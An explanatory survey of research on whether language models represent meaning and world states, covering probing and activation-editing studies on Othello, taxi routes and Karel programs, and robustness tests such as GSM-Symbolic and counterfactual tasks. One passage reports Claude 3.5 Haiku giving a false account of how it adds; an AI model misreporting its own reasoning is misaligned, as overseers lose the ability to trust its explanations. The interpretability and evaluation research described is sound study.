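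Huh and colleagues measured how similar two models are by comparing nearest neighbours. Suppose we have 1,000 photographs with captions. For each photograph, we find the ten other captions closest to its own in a language model's representations, and the ten other photographs closest to it in an image model's. The score is the average share of these ten that the two lists have in common, which would be about 0.01 by chance. If the lists shared two items on average, the score would be 0.2, which is 20 times as high as chance, but eight in ten neighbours would still differ. Huh and colleagues' scores for text and images were well above chance but much closer to 0 than to 1.

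A small collection of photographs also makes agreement easier. If it contains 11 pictures of dogs, two models that can only tell dogs from other things will list the same ten neighbours for each dog. In a collection with thousands of dogs, they would also have to agree on breeds, poses and backgrounds. A moderate score on 1,000 photographs may therefore show only that the models share broad categories. The score is also less informative if the image model was trained on captions, because it could have learned its categories from language.

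Merullo et al. (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, tested the similarity more practically. They converted an image model's vectors into input for a text-only language model. The conversion was linear, so each number in the result was a weighted sum of the original numbers. They trained only this conversion and left the language model unchanged, yet it performed competitively. Since such a simple conversion was enough, the language model must already have had states that could use visual information. But the researchers had to train the conversion, so the language model had not connected words to images itself.

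In principle, one could match the two kinds of model without labelled pairs. The relations among thousands of ordinary objects are far less regular than those among the compass directions, so there may be only one good way to match them to the relations among pictures. A successful match would show that text contains enough information to work out what many words refer to, given access to the pictures. A text-only model has nothing to match its words to, so Bender and Koller could accept this result and still deny that such a model knows what "coconut" refers to.

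### What images, tools and executed code add

Many current chatbots learn from images as well as text, but it is hard to say how much this changes their concepts. Xu and colleagues found that models trained with images were more like people on visual features. But Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4, which had also learned from images, did not improve specifically on visual judgments. Comparisons between commercial models cannot settle this, because the models also differ in size, text and later training. A better test would train two models the same way but include images for only one.

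Images are also unlikely to close the largest gap that Xu and colleagues found. A photograph shows what a flower looks like, but not how hard to grip its stem. Most chatbots don't get this kind of information, unlike robots that learn from the results of their own movements.

Tools give a model a different connection with the world. If a model queries a weather station for the temperature, the weather itself helps cause the reply, so the word "temperature" in the model's input has a link to the actual temperature that it lacks in an old article. Many tools, such as web search, mostly return more of what people have written, which adds information but not this kind of link.

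The case for executed code is stronger, and the theorem about equality helps explain why. In pretraining, a model sees only the assertions that programmers wrote, some of which are wrong. A model that writes and runs programs during reinforcement learning can choose what to test and get correct results, much like the learner with an oracle that Merrill and colleagues imagined. Bender and Koller's Java test, in which a model never sees a program run, therefore no longer describes how such models learn about code.

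Code is a special case, however, because its expressions refer to things inside the computer. Running a program can show a model what "sort" does to a list, but not what "coconut" refers to.

Given Bender and Koller's concessions, the text-only argument does not apply as it stands to most chatbots of 2026, but it still applies to many of the words these chatbots use. A chatbot may have seen thousands of pictures of coconuts and run thousands of programs that sort lists, but still have learned what "ticklish" means almost entirely from text. For such words, experiments on text-only models are still the best guide to what the chatbot could have learned.

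## Whether models represent the situations that text describes

A network may predict text without working out the situation it describes, even if the text contains enough information to do so. Suppose that in a story, Anna leaves her keys in a drawer and Ben moves them to a shelf. A network could predict that Anna will find them on the shelf because it has kept track of the keys, or because the shelf is the last place mentioned. Only a network that tracks the keys has a world model in the usual sense. To show that a network has one, researchers have to find an internal representation of the situation and then show that the network uses it.

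### How probes and interventions work

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers train a probe to predict some property of the situation from these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and a probe for whether a door in a story is open has learned the weights 2 and −1. A positive total means "open" and a negative total means "closed", so activations of 3 and 1 give 5, or "open", and activations of 1 and 4 give −2, or "closed". If the probe is usually right about new stories, the activations contain information about the door.

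A probe's success does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) describes three reasons for caution. A powerful probe can itself learn to work out the property from activations that record only the words of the story. Even a network with random weights passes on a lot of information about its input, so probes often do fairly well on it. A network may also carry information that has no effect on its output.

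A raw score is also hard to interpret on its own. Garg suggests comparing it with a floor, which is how well simple facts about the input predict the property, and a ceiling, which is how well the whole input could predict it. The share of the available gain that the probe recovers is

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A score of 0.6 is a quarter of the way from a floor of 0.5 to a ceiling of 0.9, but five-sixths of the way from a floor of 0.1 to a ceiling of 0.7. When Garg re-examined four well-known probing studies of language models in this way, some of their claims held up, but the input text alone largely explained the results behind others.

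To find out whether a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the activations so that the probe reads a different situation, then let the network finish its calculation. In the example, they could change the activations from 3 and 1 to 1 and 4. If the network then continues the story as if the door were closed, the activations affect its output in the way the researchers predicted. They should also try random changes of the same size, because any large disturbance might alter the output.

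### A network trained on Othello moves

Othello is a two-player board game played on a grid of 64 squares. A player places a disc to trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can change squares across the board, so a list of moves does not directly show who owns each square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network to predict the next move in the board game Othello from a list of the moves so far. Each move was a single token naming a square. Nothing in the data stated that the squares form a grid, that discs have colours or what the rules are. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on a much smaller collection of championship games.

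On new games, the version trained on random moves chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time. The championship version did so 5.17% of the time, and an untrained network 93.29% of the time. To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that began with it. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the new version's error rate was still only 0.02%.

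They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A probe that always predicted "empty" would have been wrong 47% of the time. The table gives the lowest error rate across layers for each kind of probe.

| Probe | Untrained network | Network trained on random games |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear (itself a small network) | 25.4% | 1.7% |

Most of the nonlinear probe's success must depend on what the network had learned, because the same kind of probe did much worse on the untrained network. This comparison matters because the probe could in theory have worked out the board itself from a record of the moves.

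The intervention is stronger evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, for example from white to black. They then compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. Editing the activations reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. The method also worked on positions that no legal game could reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised the right moves for those positions, so it must have been calculating moves from its representation of the board.

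Changing a single layer had some effect, but the edit worked best when the researchers repeated it in several layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that the network builds up its representation of the board gradually and uses it at the same time, so later layers can still draw on an unedited version.

### Mine and yours

The linear probes did badly because they were trained to detect the wrong property, whether a piece was black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or empty, where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for the black-and-white probes.

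Suppose one activation is +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and another is +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A linear probe can read whether the disc is mine or yours from the first number alone. It cannot read the disc's colour, because the disc is black when the two numbers match and white when they differ, and no weighted sum of the numbers separates those cases. Encoding discs as mine or yours also suits the game, because the rules are the same for both players and the network can use one procedure for both.

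With the right encoding, the intervention became much simpler. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a fixed pattern *d* to the activations *x* in each layer:

*x*′ = *x* + α*d*,

where α sets the strength of the change. This left 0.10 errors per position, about as few as the earlier method. They could also erase a disc by adding the pattern for "empty", which left 0.02 errors. That success makes it less likely that a complicated probe was creating the board that it seemed to find.

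However, the network's representation of the board explains only part of what it does. From about the middle of the game, the network often found the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read the whole board correctly, and the probes became less accurate near the end. By then, most empty squares may be legal moves, so a simpler rule can often work. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in these late positions, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways to find legal moves, only some of which need the full board.

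*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe could read the board even from a single-layer network. A successful probe therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network does elaborate calculation, which is another reason to give more weight to the edits than to the probes. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama and Mistral, and found that the models learned similar features of the board. So the result does not depend on one small network, but it still comes from models trained specially on Othello.

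These experiments refute the idea that a network trained to predict sequences can learn only which tokens tend to follow which, but they don't refute Bender and Koller's claim about reference. If we rotated the board by half a turn and renamed the squares to match, all the relations between the squares would stay the same. As with the compass directions, the network's representation of the squares fits more than one arrangement in the world, and nothing in the lists of moves connects it to wooden boards or plastic discs.

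### What programs do

Programs are closer to language than Othello moves are, and they have precise meanings. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) studies a network trained on programs in Karel, a teaching language whose commands move a robot around a grid. Each training text gave five examples of the grid before and after a program ran, followed by the program. The network's only training task was to predict the next token, and the text never showed where the robot was between the first command and the last.

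After training on 500,000 programs, the network wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of examples. Jin and Rinard used probes to test whether the network's activations during writing tracked the robot's position, the direction it faced and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The probes became more accurate in the second half of training, as the network wrote correct programs more often.

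But the activations might only have listed the commands so far, and the probe might have learned what each command does. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and activations the same but changed what the commands meant. One version swapped "turn left" and "turn right", and another gave all five commands different effects, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. They trained new probes to follow the robot under the new meanings. If the activations only listed the commands, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones.

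| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Small network with one layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Small network with two layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

All the probes did worse with the new meanings, as Jin and Rinard expected if the activations already contained information about what the original commands do. The largest drops are hard to interpret because they came from changing all five commands so that each one moves or turns the robot. In the original language, the commands to pick up or put down a marker do neither, so the robot may be harder to follow with the new meanings. The version that swaps left and right is a fairer comparison, and its drop is only 1.7 to 5.9 points. We should also expect a small drop there if the network represents the robot's real path, because a probe could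 get the mirrored path from it fairly easily. The control therefore supports the claim that the network represents what programs do, but gives only a rough idea of how much of the probe's score comes from the network.

Jin and Rinard also claim that the activations contain information about commands the network has not yet written, but the evidence for this is weaker. The best probe predicted the robot's state two commands ahead with 77.3% accuracy, but anyone who knew the current state could reach 75.6% by assuming it would not change. For one command ahead, the same assumption was more accurate than the probe.

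These results bear on Bender and Koller's claim that a system could learn from unit tests only if a developer had equipped it to interpret them. No developer equipped this network to interpret the examples, which it only had to predict as tokens. If it learned what the commands do, then a system doesn't need to be equipped in this way, at least for a very simple language, and text alone can contain more than form in their sense. Their Java test differs because it excludes all examples of inputs and outputs.

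Jin and Rinard's control, which they call an intervention, changes the meanings that the probe has to learn but leaves the network's activations unchanged. Unlike the Othello edits, it therefore cannot show that the network uses its representation of the robot to write the program.

### A map of Manhattan

A network can predict legal moves without representing the situation. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that chooses columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

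They therefore proposed two harder tests. The first test uses two sequences that lead to the same situation, and the model should accept the same continuations after both. The second uses two sequences that lead to different situations, and the model should recognize which continuations are possible after one but not the other.

To try these tests, Vafa and colleagues trained three networks on directions for taxi journeys through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each text gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west". The first network learned from the shortest routes, the second from routes that would be shortest if street lengths were slightly different, and the third from random walks. All three produced a legal next turn almost every time, and the first found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

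| Training routes | Same place: accepts the same continuations | Different places: finds the continuations that differ | Valid routes when 10% of turns become random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Nearly shortest | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Perfect score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

The networks trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes failed both tests and could not cope with detours. The one trained on random walks did much better, but it often accepted different continuations after two routes to the same place. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that its journeys implied, which had streets in physically impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. A map drawn from correct journeys, with random errors added at the network's error rate, was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's map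 was itself incoherent, rather than a good map that the network occasionally failed to follow.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same random-walk network and reached a different conclusion. A network with an accurate internal map will still make wrong turns if it loses track of its position, and a map reconstructed from its routes would look strange. The routes alone therefore can't show whether the error lies in the map or in the tracking of position.

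Beckmann and colleagues found a pattern of activations for each intersection. For 99.6% of the intersections, these patterns identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy on new journeys. To test whether the network used the patterns, the researchers inserted the pattern for an intersection one turn away from the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the turn that would reach the destination from that intersection. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it 8% of the time when they inserted the pattern for a random intersection. They also found a pattern for the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant places.

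The network loses track of its location because the patterns for thousands of intersections overlap in a fairly small part of its activations. When the pattern for the correct intersection weakens, the pattern for a wrong one can become stronger, and the network may output a turn that is legal only at the wrong intersection. This happened most on long journeys. Destinations in the map test were typically 32 moves away, compared with nine in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the pattern for the correct intersection after every move, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The score for accepting the same continuations at the same intersection rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

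These repairs are good evidence that many of the network's failures came from losing track of the taxi's position. They also show why Vafa and colleagues' comparison with random errors was not decisive, since the network's errors depend on how far the taxi has travelled and which intersection patterns overlap. But 0.69 is still well below a perfect score, and a correct map doesn't help someone who needs directions if the network has the wrong position.

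Vafa and colleagues' conclusion holds up better for the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy in the network trained on shortest routes, and 17% in the one trained on nearly shortest routes. The network that nearly always found the shortest route on ordinary tests therefore had one of the worst maps.

Othello shows a similar difference. When Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to Li and colleagues' networks, the one trained on random games did well and the one trained on championship games did badly. Random play may teach more about the rules because it includes mistakes and unusual positions that experts avoid. But the random training sets were much larger in both studies, so we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from variety rather than quantity.

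### Planets without gravity

A representation can be useful for one task and no help with another. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It did this accurately, even for systems it had not seen. They then asked whether it had learned anything like Newton's law, which says that the gravitational force between two bodies is

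F = G*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant.

To test whether the network had learned Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues gave it a small amount of further training on forces. Many formulas fit a few examples, so the one a learner settles on shows which kinds of explanation it favours. A physicist who already knew Newton's law would need very few examples to recognise it. The network predicted the forces poorly. When they searched for formulas that matched its predictions, they found a different one for each set of data, and none resembled Newton's law.

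They used the same idea to test Othello networks. They labeled every board position 0 or 1 at random and trained the networks on a few of these labels. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same position. The networks did this only weakly, and tended to group positions by which moves were legal next.

This is consistent with the Othello edits, which show that a network uses the board to predict moves, the task it was trained for. The newer test examines whether it also relies on the board when it learns something else. A network that groups positions by their legal moves can still have a detailed map. In the random-walk taxi network, intersections with the same legal turns also had similar patterns, but each still had its own. Beckmann and colleagues think this grouping even helps, because if the network confuses two such intersections,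 its next turn will still be legal.

The failure on planets is clearer, but understandable, because the original task did not require forces. A network could predict orbits accurately from their shapes alone, as Kepler did. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the failure persisted even with 20 billion tokens of training data, for reasons that were still unclear. The experiment shows that a network can predict accurately without finding the most general explanation, but it does not rule out that some network could find one from similar data.

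### Arithmetic by many partial rules

In arithmetic, a network can get exact answers by combining rules that are each too weak to give the answer alone. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models solve sums with a "bag of heuristics", simple rules that individual units in the network apply. One unit, for example, mainly favours the answers "5", "05" and "005", and the researchers classified it partly as responding to results between 4 and 6. But 948 and 324 are also among the ten answers it favours most, so the unit would be unreliable on its own.

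Partial rules can combine to give an exact answer. For 36 + 59, if one rule narrows the answer to between 88 and 97 and another gives its last digit as 5, only 95 fits both. This always works if the estimate is a range of ten consecutive whole numbers that includes the answer, because each last digit occurs in that range exactly once. The last-digit rule holds for every sum, so it is not a shortcut. The estimate is the weak point, because it has to be right to within about ten in a hundred for two-digit numbers but about ten in a million for six-digit numbers. A network that used only these two rules would probably fail on long sums, whereas carrying digits works for numbers of any length.

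When Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku this sum, it combined rules of this kind, but it described carrying the one. It probably learned that explanation from its training text, so the explanation need not match how it adds.

### Tracing steps in a commercial model

Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained on ordinary text, so Lindsey and colleagues had no list of possible situations to check it against, unlike researchers studying models of a board or a street map. They first trained a second network, whose parts are easier to interpret, to imitate the original model's calculations. They then traced which parts of this substitute contributed to an answer. Because the substitute only approximates the original model, a path traced through it is a hypothesis about how the original works. For the question about Dallas, the researchers tested their hypothesis by making the switch from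 Texas to California in the original model.

The Texas experiment provides the same kind of evidence as the Othello edits, because the researchers changed an intermediate fact and the answer changed as it should. But it is much less complete than the work of Li and colleagues, who tested 2,000 edited Othello positions, or Beckmann and colleagues, who tested most of the intersections in Manhattan. It doesn't show that the model has a map of the United States that it would also use to plan a journey from Dallas to Sacramento.

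Anthropic's researchers were studying a model the company developed. Anthropic has not released the model's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the edits. The company has an interest in how people see its models, but some of the findings are unfavorable. The model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route, and its explanation of how it adds is false.

### From small worlds to ordinary language

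The Othello network and the random-walk taxi network are the best evidence that a network can learn a detailed model of a situation from sequences alone and use it. Each was trained on millions of examples from a small world with fixed rules, and on almost nothing else. A chatbot has to handle many kinds of text, including novels and news reports, and the situations they can describe can't all be listed. The experiments show that next-token prediction can produce a world model, so training a chatbot this way is no reason to conclude that it lacks one, but they don't show how often chatbots use one.

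Vafa and colleagues' study of taxi routes also tested general language models on puzzles about who sits where in a row of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. The researchers then gave it two different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, and asked which further statements could also be true. The answers should have been the same, but GPT-4 scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the researchers examined only its answers. As the taxi dispute shows, inconsistent answers could come from a poor representation of the seats or from poor use of a good one.

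Further training on how situations change can help. *From Word to World* (2025) reports on language models trained to predict the results of an agent's actions in text-based environments. With enough suitable training, they kept track of the situation over many steps and helped agents make safer decisions. Their reliability depended on how complex the environment was and how well the training covered the kinds of behaviour they later met. Similarly, the taxi network trained on wandering routes could cope with a detour, unlike the one trained only on the best routes.

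A good test of a chatbot reading the story about Anna's keys would be to find the activations that represent where the keys are and change them from "shelf" to "drawer". If the chatbot only associated Anna's keys with the word "shelf", the edit might change its answer to that one question. If it had a model of the scene, the edit should also change its answers about whether the drawer is empty, whether someone who clears the shelf will find the keys, and what Ben would have to do to put them back.

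## Whether reasoning scores survive changes that should not matter

Researchers can test a model's reasoning by taking a question it tends to answer correctly, changing a detail that should not affect the reasoning, and checking whether the model still gets it right. For example, a problem about Sofia's apples needs the same steps as one about Omar's pears. If scores reliably fall when only the names change, the model's method must depend on the names in some way. The test only requires editing questions, so it works on commercial chatbots, whose activations few researchers can edit.

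### What a drop can mean

A model may score lower on altered questions for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Suppose a model correctly answers that four pens at $3 each cost $12. The table gives four such reasons why it might fail on an altered version of that question.

| Reason | Change to the question | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| The new question is harder | Orders over $10 now get a 10% discount. | Compare it with other questions that need as many steps. |
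| The new question is ambiguous | One of the four pens is faulty. | Ask people and see whether they agree on the answer. |
| The model makes a slip in arithmetic | The buyer wants 47 pens at $3.86 each. | Give the model a calculator. |
| Scores vary by chance | Only the buyer's name is different. | Ask many more questions. |

Contamination can also cause a drop, because it raises the score on the original questions. A model that has stored the answer to an original question doesn't have to work it out, but it has no stored answer to the altered version.

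### School problems with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a popular collection of school mathematics problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its test questions into templates. One question asks how many of a child's 62 toys are bouncy balls if the others are 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. The template leaves the names and numbers blank and gives a range for each number, with conditions that keep the answer a whole number. The researchers, most of them at Apple, filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test.

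The study tested 25 models, showing each one eight solved problems first and asking it to work step by step. It also used versions of the problems with two extra clauses that affect the answer, and versions with one extra clause that doesn't. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
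|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names had little effect on scores, while changing the numbers lowered them more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models imitate steps from their training data rather than reason logically. The pattern would also fit a model that had memorized the answers, because only new numbers change the answer. But it would also fit a model that reasons well and sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes.

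The extra relevant clauses change the problem itself, so they can reasonably affect accuracy. In one question, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 after that, and the model has to calculate the total price. The longer version adds a third rate after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10. A drop in accuracy here shows that longer problems are harder for the model, as they are for people. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that accuracy fell faster with each clause. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma2-9b went from 79% to 68% with one extra clause and to 42% with two. If both clauses were equally hard, the second should have reduced accuracy by the same proportion as the first, to about 59%. However, a discount that applies only to some bills may be harder to handle than another rate.

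### How much a score varies by chance

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of answering each question correctly, and its answers are independent. Out of 100 questions, it will get 100*p* right on average, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)).

If *p* is 0.8, the standard deviation is √16, or 4. About 95% of scores fall within two standard deviations of the average, so the model will usually score between 72 and 88. It could get 86 on one test and 78 on the next without any change in ability.

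Gemma2-9b got 79.1% of the new questions right. If it had a 79.1% chance of getting each of the 100 original questions right, the standard deviation of its score would be 4.1 points, so its actual score of 87 was 1.9 standard deviations above the expected score. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would happen by chance slightly more than 5% of the time. Phi-2's gap of 11.6 points is about 2.4 standard deviations, and one at least that large would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

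In ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Desi Ivanova and two colleagues ran a similar test on all 25 models. Twenty-one showed no statistically significant difference between the original and new questions, three did significantly worse on the new ones, and Llama3-8b did significantly better. Two of those four results, for Llama3-8b and Gemma-7b, may come from a copying error, because their published scores on the new questions are identical to those of their instruction-tuned versions. On the original questions, the two versions differed by 13 points for Llama3-8b and 17 for Gemma-7b.

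Mirzadeh and colleagues used a test that treats the score on the original questions as exact, but a score of 87 from only 100 answers could easily have been 83. They now accept that most of their differences are not significant on Ivanova's assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They imagine a student who always gets ten primary-school questions right and ten high-school questions wrong. She scores exactly 10 every time, whereas the formula gives a standard deviation of 2.2. They argue that someone who truly understood a question would likewise get it right whatever the names were.

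The example shows that the formula can overestimate how much scores vary by chance. But variation alone does not show poor reasoning, because even a student who understands every question makes occasional slips.

A better test compares each original question with its own variants, so that easy questions are not compared with hard ones. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models and made this comparison in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. Eight showed a significant difference, including Gemma2-9b. Chance alone would produce about one such result among 20 models, so some of the drops are probably real. The other 12 models may also have got slightly worse, because 100 original questions are too few to reliably detect a drop of two or three points.

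### Larger numbers

The new questions were also harder because they used larger numbers. In the template about toys, the total could be anything between 100 and 500, while the original total was 62. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this question right 82% of the time with the template's numbers and 87% of the time with numbers closer to the original. That difference is almost as large as the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, but it comes from a single template.

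Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked for this problem and thought it was small. They extracted the calculations from Gemma2-9b's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. If a question needs four calculations, calculation errors would make about 4% of the original answers and 7% of the new ones wrong. Such errors could then explain two or three points of Gemma2-9b's eight-point drop.

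Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers in the new questions were generally larger. When they took this into account, the difference in scores stopped being significant for four of the eight models. They also tested whether different instructions would help. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, so it had probably been making arithmetic errors. A small version of Gemma no longer did worse on the new questions when it first had to list the quantities in each one, which suggests that it had been losing track of them. For Gemma2-9b and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except that the models were repeating patterns from training. These explanations are based only on the models' answers, and all the models are small and old, but the differences among them make it hard to attribute every drop to a single cause.

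### The clause that changes nothing

The irrelevant clauses lowered scores far more. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Every model did much worse on questions like this, and Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that all the drops were too large to be chance. o1-mini did the unnecessary subtraction correctly, so arithmetic was not the problem in this case either.

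Some of the questions may be ambiguous, however. People usually expect every number in a school problem to be there for a reason, so they might wonder whether the small kiwis are supposed to count. Mirzadeh and colleagues report no scores for people, so we don't know how many would also answer 185. In one of the clearer cases, Liam buys school supplies that cost $291 in total, and the question asks what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90, which is wrong on any sensible reading.

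*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the experiment in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. On the full set, scores dropped about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were truly irrelevant and kept only 117 questions. On those questions, no model's score fell by more than about two points, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

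Improvements in the models cannot explain this result, because the drop also disappeared for GPT-4o, which the post tested in its August 2024 version. The choice of questions must have made the difference. The post concludes that the models were making a reasonable guess that the extra information mattered.

This is plausible for many of the questions, but the filter may have been too strict. It removed a question that mentions that the same bags held 8 kilograms each last season. Most people would ignore last season's weight, and a model that used it would make the same kind of mistake as o1-preview did with last year's prices. Because a language model did the filtering, it may also have kept the clauses that are easiest for language models to ignore. A second model given the same task kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, although the drops on its selection were not significant either.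 The best way to settle this would be to give people the full set and keep the questions on which nearly all of them agree.

### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

A model might handle new numbers well and still depend on the usual rules of a task. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested this by changing the rules. One example is addition in base 9, where the digits go only up to 8 and "10" means nine. To add 27 and 65, we add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. Then 2, 6 and the carried 1 make nine, which we write as 10. The answer is 103, whereas in base 10 it would be 92.

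The researchers also checked whether each model had understood the new rule by asking an easier question, such as which number comes next in base 9. These are GPT-4's scores when it worked step by step, except in the logic check, where it answered directly.

| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Score with usual rule | Score with changed rule | Score on the easier check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
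| Add two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Predict what a program prints | Lists count from 0 | Lists count from 1 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Judge whether chess moves are legal | Normal starting positions | Knights and bishops swapped | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Draw logical conclusions | Premises fit common sense | Premises contradict it | 99% | 83% | 97% |

The chess result is the most striking because guessing would have scored 50%. GPT-4 could say where the swapped pieces started but apparently could not use that information to judge the moves. It kept most of its ability in logic, however. Wu and colleagues conclude that models have some general skill but also rely on procedures that work only under the usual conditions.

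Base 9 may also be harder than base 10. Its sums have more digits on average, and a person used to base 10 would need more time too. Comparing base 9 with base 8 is more informative, because base 8 differs more from base 10 but programmers use it far more often. GPT-4 scored 60% in base 8, so how common a base is seems to matter more than how close it is to base 10. McCoy and colleagues found the same with shift ciphers.

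After seeing 16 worked examples, GPT-4 got 88% of the sums in base 9 right, much better than it did without them. That is hard to explain if it could only recite stored answers. But it still did worse than in base 10, where it got nearly all the sums right. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people with enough time would show no such gap.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

A dispute about analogies shows why it helps to test people as well as models. If "a b c" changes to "a b d", then "r s t" should change to "r s u", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved such problems at least as well as university students, without special training.

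Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then used alphabets in a different order. If "b" and "u" trade places, the alphabet starts "a u c d" and "b" comes after "t". Now "r s t" should change to "r s b", and a solver who answers "r s u" is still using the ordinary alphabet. People did nearly as well as before, but the GPT models did much worse. People's success makes it hard to argue that the new problems were too difficult or unclear.

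Webb and colleagues replied that the new problems require counting along an unfamiliar list, which language models do badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it did about as well as people. This is a good reply to the claim that GPT-4 could not find the rule, because it had to find the rule before it could write code to apply it. But the people in Lewis and Mitchell's study did their own counting, so GPT-4 may have understood the analogy and still been less able than a person to solve the problems without running code.

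### Alice's brother

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) used a much shorter problem: if Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters, how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is 7, because Alice is his sister too. The researchers wrote four versions with different numbers and gave each model every version many times.

GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had 4 brothers and 1 sister, and almost always wrong when she had 4 sisters and 1 brother. It answered each version 60 times with each set of instructions. The standard deviation of accuracy over 60 attempts is at most 6.5 percentage points, so chance cannot explain such a large difference. Ambiguity cannot explain it either, because every version relies on the same assumption that all the children have the same parents.

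Models did well on easier questions about the same family. One asks how many girls there are in total, which requires the same sum and has the same answer as the original question. The models could therefore evidently do the arithmetic and tell that Alice is a girl. Their difficulty with the original seems to lie in working out family relations from her brother's position.

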